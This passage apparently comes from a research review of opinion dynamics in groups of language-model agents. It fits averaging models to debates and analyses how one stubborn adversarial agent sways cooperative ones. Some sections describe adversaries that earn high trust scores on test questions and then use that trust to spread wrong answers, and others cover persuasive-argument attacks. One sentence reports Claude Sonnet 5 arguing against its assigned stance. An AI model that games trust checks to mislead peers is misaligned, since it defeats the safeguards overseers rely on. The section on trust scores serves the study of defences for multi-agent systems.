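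Part of the shared pull may come from how Probine and colleagues measured opinions. A program scored each post by its similarity to a reference text for each side, or scored the agent's instructions if the agent had not yet posted. If posts generally score higher than instructions, an agent's score would rise with its first post even if its opinion had not changed. Probine and colleagues treat the pull as a combination of trained views, prompting and measurement effects.

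### Dialogues that follow the classical models

The conversations about an invented man called Noah suggest the opposite. The squared errors that He and colleagues report for DeGroot's rule imply a typical error per update, on their sentiment scale, of about 0.01 for DeepSeek V3, 0.03 for Qwen2.5, 0.06 for GPT-4o mini, 0.07 for Llama 3.3 and 0.11 for Mistral Large.

Besides the neutral topic, two features of the study by He and colleagues favour a good fit. The prompt told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. The study also measured errors in the opinions themselves, so once a group has agreed and its opinions have stopped changing, almost any set of weights fits the remaining rounds. Pokharel and Dantu avoided this problem by scoring the changes between rounds.

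These features may explain why this study found a better fit than the others, but they don't explain why Mistral Large did so much worse than DeepSeek V3 on the same topic with the same prompt. He and colleagues suggest that Mistral Large combines messages in some other way, but they don't say how.

Applying DeGroot's rule to the fitted weights for a group of all five models gives 36 percent of the social power to Mistral Large, 32 percent to Qwen2.5, 16 percent to DeepSeek V3, 9 percent to Llama 3.3 and 7 percent to GPT-4o mini. In a separate conversation, where agents could also see their own first message, the Friedkin–Johnsen fit gives Mistral Large more than 99 percent in the long run, because it is the only model with appreciable stubbornness (0.14).

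Mistral Large leads in both, but whether it has a narrow lead or complete control depends on one uncertain estimate. Each model also had only one assigned stance, so its power may reflect that stance more than the model itself.

Other experiments confirm that the topic affects how opinions shift. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, gave groups of 30 agents the same distribution of starting opinions on eight claims. On a scale from −1 to 1, without outside campaigns, the average opinion fell by 0.15 on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. It moved least on contested claims. When two campaigns competed over the MMR claim, about two fifths of the total change matched the change without campaigns.

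The pull can affect speakers as well as listeners. Nasim and Fay assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but it argued the opposite in 97 percent of its messages. An experimenter who assumed it had followed its instructions would misjudge its influence.

A trained view can't explain every change, though. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) gives each agent a persona committed to one side, then compares groups of ten agents with and without discussion. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side in all five models tested. With discussion, the differences between agents collapsed for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but not for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Claude agents moved by a median of 0.53 with discussion and 0.22 without it. If these models have a trained view, it had much less effect without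 discussion.

### Changes of mind without peers

On test questions, too, agents change their answers both with and without peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two kinds of change using five copies of GPT-4o and 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the copies disagreed. Starting from the same first answer each time, each agent answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the other agents' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

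| Condition | Agents that changed their answer | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.9% |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% |

Agents gained 5.3 of the 9.0 percentage points in accuracy by reconsidering alone, without any peers. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time both after agents reconsidered alone and after the full exchange.

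Peers still changed many answers. Among agents that kept their answer when alone, 29.3 percent switched to a peer's answer after seeing their peers' answers, and another 14.9 percent switched only when they also saw the reasoning. These 487 switches didn't reliably improve accuracy, since 146 corrected an error, 166 introduced one and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

In this experiment, agents rarely switched to an answer that none of the five had given at first. Seeing one another's reasoning as well as their answers made this even less common, reducing it from 12 percent of changes to 1.4 percent.

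How often an agent changes its answer when working alone depends heavily on the model. On the same benchmark, Hao and colleagues found a rate of 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus. Seeing peers' answers reduced Qwen3-Plus's rate to 48 percent. The prompt's wording also affects the rate. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 16.7 percent of its answers when asked to "reconsider" and 8.8 percent when asked to answer again.

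Some of these changes are probably random rather than a return to a settled view. If all copies had the same hidden view, they would tend to agree after enough reflection. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tracks groups of three agents over twelve rounds on questions where they initially disagreed. Between 94 and 99 percent of groups were unanimous after debate, but only about 36 percent were after reflection alone. Groups that started split two to one and became unanimous chose the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases. Starting opinions clearly matter more here than in the discussions of vaccines and gun control.

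### Power over part of the outcome

When the group's final opinion also depends on a hidden anchor, the agents' powers no longer add up to 1. In the cooperative three-agent group, the agents start at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 with equal self-weights. Suppose all three are also pulled toward 0.9 with a strength of 0.34, the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated for Llama. The weight of the starting opinions then falls each round to 66 percent of its previous value.

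| Rounds | Power of agent 1 | Power of agents 2 and 3, each | Weight of the anchor | Group opinion, weighted by centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.136 | 0.564 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.875 | 0.848 |

Agent 1 always has 1.2 times the power of each other agent, so an equal pull on everyone doesn't change the predicted ranking. The same is true with the repelling tie, because those weights also add up to 1. But the ranking applies only to the part of the outcome that comes from the starting opinions, which falls from 44 percent after two rounds to 13 percent after five.

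If the agents run different models, their anchors may differ in position and strength, so one model can dominate through its anchor. The mathematics is the same as for stubbornness, with the anchor in place of the starting opinion. If agents A and B had hidden anchors of the same strength instead of a stubbornness of 0.5 each, their powers of 56 and 44 percent would become the long-run weights of the two anchors, and their starting opinions would eventually have no effect. If only B had an anchor, both agents would end at that anchor, even if A had more power under DeGroot's rule.

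The DeGroot–Friedkin model, signed or not, predicts whose starting opinion carries the most weight, but it can't predict whose trained view will prevail. When copies of one language model share an anchor, their trained view can determine the answer without any copy dominating the others.

A report of an agent's share of power should therefore also state the agents' combined power. In the example, agent 1 still has 37.5 percent of the combined power after five rounds, but lowering its starting opinion from 0.8 to 0.3 would reduce the group's opinion by only 0.02.

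## Five agents on test questions: who becomes most influential

The averaging models are more likely to work on test questions than in discussions of vaccines or gun control, because starting opinions have more effect. Bause and colleagues used test questions to study which agent dominates a debate. They found that influence is very uneven, even when every agent reads every other agent, and goes mainly to agents that are confident in their first answer. An agent's confidence can vary from question to question, so a fixed interaction matrix can't identify which agent will dominate.

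### The debates

In each debate, five agents read all of one another's messages for five rounds. The agents appear to have been copies of one model, either GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters. Bause and colleagues took 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, 300 from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and 100 from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning.

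In the neutral condition, all five agents had the same instructions. In the other conditions, prompts gave them different roles (teacher, mathematician, doctor, careless student and rookie), different communication styles or different fields of expertise. In every round, each agent stated an answer, its reasoning and a probability for each option. The other agents did not see the probabilities, so an agent's confidence could affect them only through its answer and reasoning.

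### From reported probabilities to influence

Bause and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen update to each debate separately. With five agents, each fit has 25 numbers to estimate: five values of stubbornness (γ), five of α (which sets how much of its previous opinion an agent keeps), and 15 independent weights in the interaction matrix. They don't describe the fitting procedure in detail, but they adopt the set-up of *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. In that paper, a program calculates the debate that would result from a set of numbers, then adjusts the numbers within fixed bounds to minimize the squared difference between the calculated and reported probabilities.

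The fitted numbers determine each agent's influence. Let H be the table of weights that agents give to current opinions, their own included. If at least one agent is stubborn and its opinion reaches the others, agent j's share of the group's final average is

$$\pi_j = \gamma_j \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_i \left[(I-H)^{-1}\right]_{ij}$$

Friedkin defines power this way for groups that need not agree. Suppose all five agents divide their attention equally and have an α of 0.5, but one stubborn agent has a γ of 0.4 and the others have a γ of 0.05. The stubborn agent then has 62 percent of the influence, and the others have about 9 percent each.

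The mean squared error of the fits was about 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045 in a probability. The mean for each combination of model, prompt and test ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006. The smallest errors came from GPT-5.4 Mini on BBQ, where the average of the agents' first answers was right more than 90 percent of the time. The agents probably agreed on most of those questions from the start, so there was little change in their answers to explain.

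### Confidence, stubbornness and roles

In most debates, a few agents had most of the influence, and which agents these were changed with the question. The best predictor was an agent's confidence relative to that of its peers. Bause and colleagues measure confidence by how concentrated an agent's first probabilities are:

$$C_j = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} s_{j,c}\,\ln s_{j,c}$$

Here d is the number of options and $s_{j,c}$ is the probability that agent j first gives to option c. An agent's confidence is 0 if it gives all options equal probability and 1 if it is certain of one. With five options, an agent that gives one option 0.8 and the rest 0.05 each has a confidence of 0.52. An agent that gives one option 0.6 and the rest 0.1 each has a confidence of 0.24. An agent's relative confidence is its confidence divided by that of the second most confident agent. If these two agents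 are the most confident in the group, the first has a relative confidence of about 2.2.

The researchers then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict influence from measures like these. On test data, the predictions explained 70 percent of the variation in influence. A classifier for identifying the most influential agent was 90 percent accurate.

The classifier seems to have judged each agent separately as most influential or not, so its accuracy is better compared with the 80 percent it would get by always answering "no" than with the 20 percent expected from choosing one of five agents at random. If it had picked exactly one agent per debate, every wrong pick would have produced two wrong judgments out of five. An accuracy of 0.9 would then mean that it picked the right agent in 75 percent of debates, which is still far better than chance.

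One predictor was competence, the probability that an agent initially gave to the correct answer. In a simpler regression, competence and confidence were the strongest positive predictors. Someone forecasting a debate without the answer key couldn't use competence, so their forecasts would probably be less accurate.

Stubborn agents had the most influence, partly because the calculation multiplies each agent's influence by its γ. The more informative finding is that confident agents kept their initial answers more often, whether or not the majority agreed with them.

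An agent's assigned role also changed its influence, in similar ways across the three models. Bause and colleagues suggest that some roles make an agent seem more confident to the others. A role might also make the agent itself more or less willing to change its answer, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

A professional title alone may add little to a speaker's influence. *Who Convinced Whom?* varied how a prompt described a speaker while keeping the speaker's message the same. Describing the speaker as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied the odds of the speaker's answer over the listener's own by about 1.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 for Gemma-4-E4B. Changing the speaker's stated track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7, respectively.

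Hao and colleagues found confidence much less useful for predicting which agents yield to their peers. They looked at copies of GPT-4o that began with the correct answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, and predicted which would switch to a peer's wrong answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the number of agents supporting each answer scored 0.79, while those based on confidence and other features unrelated to peer support scored 0.48.

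The selection of agents may explain much of the difference, since the least confident agents had often changed their answers alone and so dropped out of the comparison. In another test, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus three peers with a wrong answer and one with the right answer, on questions each model had first answered correctly. When a model gave up its answer, its confidence was lower by 1.3 standard deviations for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Qwen3-Plus. Confidence therefore helps predict resistance, but a forecast should also account for how many agents start on each side.

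### Groups of different models

Debates among copies of one model can't show which model would dominate a mixed group. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs drawn from seven open models on sentiment, sarcasm and common-sense questions. One model gave a label, read a disagreeing peer's label and explanation, and answered again. The researchers repeated each step ten times to estimate how far the model's answer probabilities moved.

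Across models and tasks, the more certain models, meaning those that answered more consistently, tended to be easier to influence. For example, Gemma 3 27B almost always gave the same label when it judged a sarcasm example repeatedly, yet it was the most easily influenced listener on that task. Differences between listeners were larger than differences between speakers.

These results may be compatible with those of Bause and colleagues, who compared copies of the same model on the same question. Differences in confidence between such copies are more likely to reflect how each copy reasoned. When different models are compared, a model that labels almost every text sarcastic will be very consistent even without strong evidence about any one text. Confidence may therefore be useful for ranking copies of one model but not for ranking different models.

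Weights measured among copies of one model may not carry over to mixed groups. Laustsen and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b was 17 to 79 percent less susceptible to other models than to a copy of itself, depending on the task. Llama 3.3 70B was 13 to 27 percent more susceptible to other models.

In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), model size predicted dominance. The 24 agents in its game were split equally among a large, a medium and a small model from one family, and each model started with its own meaningless five-letter label. A randomly chosen speaker said a label, and a randomly chosen listener added it to a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard.

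In all seven families, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. When only two sizes played, the larger model won 67 to 83 percent of games, compared with 50 percent by chance. Three models of similar size from different families won 39, 36 and 25 percent, so none was clearly dominant. Every agent was equally likely to speak to every other, so differences in network position can't explain the larger models' success. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models more strongly favour the most common label in their memory, which makes their messages more consistent.

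Laustsen and colleagues found no such advantage for larger models after one exchange between different models. A small difference may decide the outcome only after many exchanges, and it may matter more when labels have no meaning and there are no arguments to assess. Even so, if one model in a long exchange is much stronger than the others, its strength may predict the outcome better than its place in the network.

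### An interaction matrix that changes with the question

If five agents all read one another and divide their attention equally, each has a centrality of one fifth. If they also start with equal self-weights, the DeGroot–Friedkin model predicts that they will have equal power in every debate. The unequal influence that Bause and colleagues found must therefore come from factors outside the communication graph, such as stubbornness, self-weights and the attention that particular messages attract.

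A fitted interaction matrix can include unequal attention, but it is available only after the debate and must be refitted for each question. Averaging the matrices over many questions could reveal lasting differences between agents, such as the mathematician and the rookie. The neutral condition has no lasting differences, because the agents are the same model with the same instructions. Their first answers differ by chance, and the copy that happens to be confident tends to lead.

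This conflicts with DeGroot's rule, under which an agent's power doesn't depend on its starting opinion. If confidence determines influence, power moves with the opinion. One rule that Bause and colleagues consider is

$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{\beta C_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta C_k}}$$

where β sets how strongly the group favours confident agents. With a β of 5, one agent with a confidence of 0.52 among four with 0.24 gets half the influence. If another copy holds the confident opinion on the next question, that copy gets half instead.

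Bause and colleagues also fitted a single set of parameters to all questions, choosing the set that gave the most accurate answers. On MMLU-Pro, the debates were more accurate than these fixed weights in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, by an average of 1.3 percentage points. The debates were more accurate in only 5 of 12 on BBQ and 1 of 12 on CommonsenseQA. Influence may still have changed with the question on those two tests, but any such change did not reliably make the group more accurate.

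### Describing a finished debate and forecasting a new one

A model refitted to every question can describe each debate closely without predicting the next one. With 25 adjustable parameters per debate, some of the close fit comes from the model's flexibility. On BBQ, which has three options per question, five rounds of updates from five agents provide only 50 independent probabilities to fit. If the agents agree early, the later rounds add little information because the probabilities hardly change.

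Stubbornness is particularly hard to estimate from a short debate. In the first update, an agent's initial opinion is also its current opinion, so γ and α have the same effect. They can be estimated separately only from later rounds, but the influence formula depends directly on γ.

*Preserving Privacy of the Influence Structure in Friedkin-Johnsen Systems* (2020) shows that an observer can recover the weights if no agent's opinions over time are a linear combination of the others'. Copies of one model may come close to violating this condition. If two copies report the same probabilities throughout, an observer may be able to recover their combined influence on the others but not each copy's share. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes a harder case, where an observer knows only the first and last opinions. If no agent is stubborn and the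 group reaches consensus, many sets of weights can explain the same outcome.

Bause and colleagues' agents usually reached consensus, which under the Friedkin–Johnsen update suggests little or no stubbornness. The influence formula can then magnify tiny differences in stubbornness. Suppose five agents attend to one another equally with an α of 0.5, and one has a γ of 0.002 while the others have 0.0005. The formula gives the first agent about 50 percent of the long-run influence, but after five rounds its starting opinion has only about 20 percent of the weight. Bause and colleagues excluded the 4 percent of fitted debates where the calculation was most sensitive to small errors, but their cutoff would not exclude this example.

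The influence fitted to one agent may also reflect changes that the others would have made anyway. Unlike Hao and colleagues, Bause and colleagues did not compare their debates with agents that reconsidered alone. If the agents all drift toward an answer that their model favours, the agent that started with that answer will appear to have persuaded the rest. That agent may also have been the most confident, which would make confidence look like a cause of influence.

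In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, fits to all ten rounds of debates that included an adversarial agent explained 85 to 98 percent of the variation in opinions, depending on the model and test. Parameters fitted only to the first seven rounds explained 77 to 97 percent of the variation in rounds eight to ten. These forecasts are good, but they require data from the first seven rounds of the same debate.

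The random forests come closer to forecasting a new debate, because most of their information is available once the agents have given their first answers. But they predict the influence estimated from the fit, so any errors in that estimate carry over into their predictions. A stricter test would fit the rule on some questions, use it to calculate the agents' final probabilities on others, and compare these with the probabilities the agents report.

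Researchers can also set the parameters before a debate. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent an explicit belief that follows a Friedkin–Johnsen update with a chosen level of stubbornness. Fits to the resulting conversations recovered the chosen levels, although expressing the beliefs in language distorted them differently across models. Llama's, for example, shifted uniformly downward. The recovered levels show that a fit can detect stubbornness that researchers built in, but not that ordinary agents have a stable level of it.

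### Repelling ties are missing from the fits

Bause and colleagues fit only weights of zero or more, so if one agent moves away from another, the closest the fit can come to representing this is a weight of zero.

Agents may well move away from their peers' views at times. Laustsen and colleagues found that a disagreeing message strengthened the listener's original view in about 15 percent of exchanges on sarcasm, 12 percent on common-sense questions and 7 percent on sentiment, and in more than 40 percent for some pairs of models. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the three models Bause and colleagues used, showed the strongest reactions. The message may not have caused some of these changes, because Laustsen and colleagues compared answers before and after it but did not test listeners that reconsidered without a message.

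A small fitting error doesn't rule out repulsion. In the three-agent debate with a repelling tie, agent 2 gives agent 1 a relative weight of 1.2 and agent 3 a weight of −0.2. If everything else is estimated correctly, the best fit with non-negative weights gives them 1 and 0. From starting opinions of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, that fit puts agent 2's opinion at 0.63 after one round instead of 0.70. Averaged over the three agents, the squared error is 0.0015, which is below the 0.002 that Bause and colleagues report.

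The effect on power can be much larger. Replacing −0.2 with 0 lowers agent 1's long-run power from 96 percent to 71 percent. Testing the signed model would therefore require fits that allow negative weights and a comparison in which agents reconsider their answers alone.

### When a dominant agent improves accuracy

Bause and colleagues also derive when it helps a group to concentrate influence on a few agents. They measure error by the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. For given first opinions, the group's expected error is

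$$\sum_j \pi_j\,e_j - D$$

where $e_j$ is agent j's expected error and D is the spread of the agents' opinions, weighted by influence. Averaging different opinions lowers the error because some of their mistakes cancel. Shifting influence to more accurate agents lowers the first term but usually reduces D as well. Concentration helps only if the gain from relying on better agents is larger than the loss of diversity.

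Suppose five agents answer questions that each have five options. On each question, one agent is competent and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, while the other four give every option 0.2. With equal influence, the group gives the correct answer 0.34, and its squared error summed over the options is 0.54. If one agent has all the influence, the error is 0.01 when that agent is the competent one and 0.80 when it is not. Giving one agent all the influence therefore has a lower average error than equal influence if the wrong agent is chosen less than about 68 percent of the time. Random choice would pick the wrong agent 80 percent of the time, so it would do worse than equal influence.

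A lower Brier error doesn't always mean more correct answers, though. In this example, equal influence picks the correct option every time, because that option receives 0.34, more than any other. A group in which the wrong agent dominated two thirds of the time would answer fewer than half the questions correctly.

Concentrated influence can produce more correct answers when most agents share a mistake. If the other four agents each give the same wrong option 0.6 and every other option 0.1, equal influence gives the wrong option 0.485 and the correct one only 0.26, so the group needs the competent agent to dominate. That agent is also the most confident in this example, so basing influence on confidence would produce the right answer. If a mistaken agent were the most confident, the same rule would spread its mistake.

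In the debates of Bause and colleagues, confident agents tended to be more competent, but an agent's influence was more closely related to its stubbornness than to its competence. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that debate among three copies of a model improved accuracy over an initial majority vote by at most 1.2 percentage points. All three agents also agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often when they debated than when they reflected alone.

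## One adversarial debater among cooperative ones

In debates between copies of one model, the agents with the most influence tended to keep their first answers, but which copies did so changed from question to question. An adversarial agent keeps its answer because of its instructions, so we know before the debate starts that it will be stubborn. This should make its power easier to predict.

### Power in proportion to stubbornness

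Suppose N agents give equal weight to everyone's current opinion, including their own, and differ only in stubbornness. Each agent then responds to the same thing, the group's average opinion $\bar y$. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen update, once opinions stop changing, agent i's opinion is

$$y_i = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,\bar y$$

where $s_i$ is its initial opinion. Adding up these equations for all N agents gives

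$$N\bar y = \sum_i \gamma_i s_i + N\bar y - \bar y\sum_i \gamma_i$$

The two $N\bar y$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\bar y = \sum_j \frac{\gamma_j}{\sum_k \gamma_k}\,s_j$$

Agent j's power is therefore its own stubbornness divided by the total stubbornness of the group.

An adversary with a γ of 0.9 among four cooperative agents with a γ of 0.1 has 0.9/1.3, or 69 percent, of the social power, and each cooperative agent has 8 percent. Centrality gives all five agents 20 percent, because they all get the same attention.

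This difference can change the group's answer. Suppose the adversary is certain of a wrong option and the others each give it a probability of 0.1. If power followed centrality, the group's probability would end at 0.28 and the group would reject the option. With these levels of stubbornness, the group's average ends at 0.72 and each cooperative agent's probability at 0.66.

The adversary gains this influence gradually, however. Its initial opinion makes up 42 percent of the group's average after two rounds, 58 percent after five and 67 percent after ten. The cooperative agents don't rate the wrong option above 0.5 until the fifth round, so an experimenter who stops after two rounds could miss that the adversary comes to dominate.

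The adversary would lose its majority if there were nine cooperative agents instead of four, or if each of the four had a γ of at least 0.225.

### An adversary in three positions

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (March 2026) tests this kind of prediction on language models. Its debates lasted ten rounds and usually had six agents, one of them an adversary that defended a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own. The agents either all read each other's responses or were connected in a star network, with the adversary at the centre or in an outer position.

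Abedini and colleagues used six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 3 14B. The agents answered 100 everyday reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 questions from ToolBench about which software tool suits a request. In every round, each agent reported a probability for each option.

The theory assumes that the adversary never moves. It describes each cooperative agent by its peer pull, ψ, which is the share of its final opinion that comes from what it hears instead of from its own initial opinion:

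$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}$$

An agent with a γ of 0.2 and an α of 0, for example, has a ψ of 0.8. The middle columns of the table apply the theory's formulas to agents with this ψ that divide their attention equally among those they hear. The last column gives the measured success rate, which is how often a cooperative agent began with the right answer but ended with a wrong one when the adversary was present. This rate covers only questions that every cooperative agent got right at the end of a debate without an adversary.

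| Adversary's position | Predicted power, 4 agents | Predicted power, 6 agents | Predicted power, 8 agents | Measured success, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 85% | 83% | 83% | 65% |
| Complete network | 68% | 54% | 44% | 33% |
| Outer position in a star | 55% | 40% | 31% | 24% |

The success rates are averages over all the models and both sets of questions. They can't be compared directly with the predicted powers, because power is a share of the final opinion, while the success rate is based on the number of changed answers. But the three positions do rank in the predicted order.

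Centrality predicts the same order. In a group of six, the centre of a star has a centrality of 1/2, an agent in a complete network has 1/6, and an outer agent in the star has 1/10. We therefore can't tell from the ranking of positions whether stubbornness matters.

The adversary's success rate in the complete network is more informative. If the adversary had only a sixth of the power and the other agents each gave its answer a probability of 0.1, the group would settle on a probability of 0.25 and nobody would switch. In the experiment, about a third of the answers changed. Either the adversary's persistence gave it extra power or the other agents gave it extra attention. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations, because an adversary could have instructions to be persuasive as well as stubborn.

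### When one stubborn agent prevails

An agent that never changes its answer eventually brings all the others to that answer if they have no lasting attachment to their own (γ = 0), as in the earlier example where only B was stubborn.

If they have some attachment, the adversary needs more than that to get over half of the power. Abedini and colleagues derive a condition for each position. For six agents they come to the following:

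- At the centre of a star, the adversary needs the others to have a ψ above 0.4. The weight they give it relative to other peers doesn't matter, because the outer agents hear nobody else.
- In a complete network where ψ is 0.8, it needs more than a sixth of the others' attention.
- In an outer position where ψ is 0.8, it needs more than 35 percent of the centre's attention.

The experiments also varied how easily the cooperative agents changed their minds and how persuasive they were. Making them more resistant generally protected them, as the formula predicts. Raising the γ of the four cooperative agents in the first example from 0.1 to 0.3 would reduce the adversary's share from 69 to 43 percent. But making the cooperative agents more persuasive, which in the model means raising the weight they give one another, protected them most consistently. Ministral, the smallest model, remained vulnerable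 in every setting.

The Friedkin–Johnsen update fit these debates closely and successfully forecast rounds eight to ten, but both results are weaker evidence than they look. Opinions usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven might also have done well. An adversary that repeats one answer also simplifies the debate, because the other agents mostly drift toward a fixed point or stay where they are. The fit was loosest for Ministral, whose opinions moved more erratically.

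Re-estimating the parameters after each new round improved the forecasts for all six models, which suggests that the weights shift somewhat during a debate. The theory assumes they stay constant.

### Lowering trust in the adversary

In a complete network, let w be the share of attention that each cooperative agent gives the adversary. The weight of the adversary's answer in a cooperative agent's final opinion is then

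$$\frac{\psi w}{1-\psi(1-w)}$$

With a ψ of 0.8, the adversary's influence is 44 percent when w is 0.2 and 29 percent when w is 0.1. Halving trust removes only about a third of that influence, because the adversary keeps repeating itself and the cooperative agents pass its influence on to one another.

Abedini and colleagues tried to lower w directly. A central program tested the agents on questions with known answers and turned each agent's accuracy into a trust score. It then attached the scores to the agents' messages, and the listeners were instructed to base their decision mainly on the scores. In one version, the program set the scores after ten test questions and never changed them. The table shows the adversary's success rate.

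| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, adversary passes the test | Updated scores, adversary passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

An adversary that answered the test questions correctly earned a high score and then misused it. With gpt-oss-120b, the adversary's success rate rose from 9 percent without scores to 95 percent with them. Continuing to update the scores on a random fifth of the later questions undid much of the harm.

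Skipping the initial test and starting every agent with equal trust, then updating that trust in the same way, also worked against the ordinary adversary in four models. With MiniMax, however, it increased the adversary's success from 10 to 16 percent.

The adversary defended its answer on the main questions in every column, so the differences come mainly from how much the others trusted it. A stubborn agent keeps pushing for longer, but how far each push moves the others depends on their trust in it. The most stubborn agent in a group may therefore not be the most influential. For example, in *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, which had no adversary, Grok 4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3 percent of cases, but the other models cited its reasoning 446 times when changing their verdicts, compared with 899 times for GPT-4.1.

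### More agents and more rounds

The theory predicts that adding cooperative agents weakens an adversary in every position, though only slightly at the centre of a star. When Abedini and colleagues increased the group from four to eight agents, the adversary's success generally fell and, as predicted, fell least when it was at the centre.

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that one adversary with coherent and confident arguments lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 percent. Adding agents, debate rounds or simple defences in the prompts did not reliably help.

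The theory can fit both results, depending on how attention changes as the group grows. If each listener spreads its attention equally, every new agent reduces the adversary's share. If the adversary's arguments are striking enough to hold a fifth of everyone's attention in a group of any size, its predicted power with a ψ of 0.8 falls only from 54 percent among six agents to 47 percent among twenty, and never drops below 44 percent. An experimenter would need to measure w at several group sizes to tell which description is right.

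The result about rounds fits the stubbornness formula. A longer debate gives a persistent adversary more time to increase its share, which in the first example rises from 42 percent after two rounds to 67 percent after ten.

Kraidia and colleagues also found that two techniques for improving a model's answers could strengthen the attack: generating several candidate responses and choosing the best, and looking up documents to support an answer. Both could make a flawed argument seem more credible, even when the documents matched the question poorly. In the model's terms, they increase the weight that other agents give the adversary without making it more stubborn.

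### What makes a wrong answer persuasive

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied how wrong answers influence an agent without repeated rounds of debate. One agent read the answers and reasons of five peers, in random order, and made a single decision. Zero to five of the peers were adversaries, who all argued for the same wrong option.

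The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy as the decider when its peers were copies of GPT-4o. The first two columns come from BBQ, the test for social stereotypes. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the right response is to say so.

| Adversaries among five peers | Ambiguous questions on gender | Questions on gender with the answer in the text | Science and engineering questions |
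|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 93.5% | 53.8% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 65.9% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 49.7% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 38.8% | 19.5% |

One adversary made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply once adversaries were in the majority. Other models followed a similar pattern, although some, such as Qwen2.5 7B, began to decline with the first adversary. The accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini also fell on the ambiguous gender questions, from 97.5 percent with no adversaries to 21.5 percent with five.

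Averaging would produce roughly the same sharp fall at three adversaries. If the decider gives all five peers equal weight and picks the option with the most support, two wrong peers leave its choice unchanged and three reverse it. The decider's instructions were to answer based on the other agents' responses, which also encouraged it to follow them.

A lone adversary did much better in the ten-round debates of Abedini and colleagues, where about a third of the answers changed in the complete network. The two experiments use different models, questions and instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The difference is still consistent with the first example, in which the adversary's answer makes up 18 percent of a cooperative agent's opinion after one round and 59 percent after ten.

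Ko and colleagues then varied the adversaries and found that more capable ones were generally more harmful. With Qwen2.5 7B as the decider and three adversaries, accuracy on the academic questions of MMLU-Pro was 29.9 percent when the adversaries were also 7B models and 22.6 percent when they were 14B models from the same family.

The adversaries' similarity to the decider also mattered. When Gemma 3 12B was the decider, three adversarial copies of the same model reduced its accuracy on BBQ to 76.3 percent, whereas three GPT-4o adversaries left it at 85.6 percent. Each weight in the interaction matrix therefore has to describe a pair of models, because a single persuasiveness score for each speaker would miss this effect.

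Longer messages also had more influence in some cases. With Qwen2.5 14B in every role, accuracy on the gender questions with the answer in the text fell from 81.4 to 71.9 percent when a lone adversary expanded its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs while the other peers kept to one sentence. Adding a second adversary with a one-sentence argument lowered it further, to 65.1 percent. The extra length made almost no difference on the ambiguous questions and lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by less than three percentage points.

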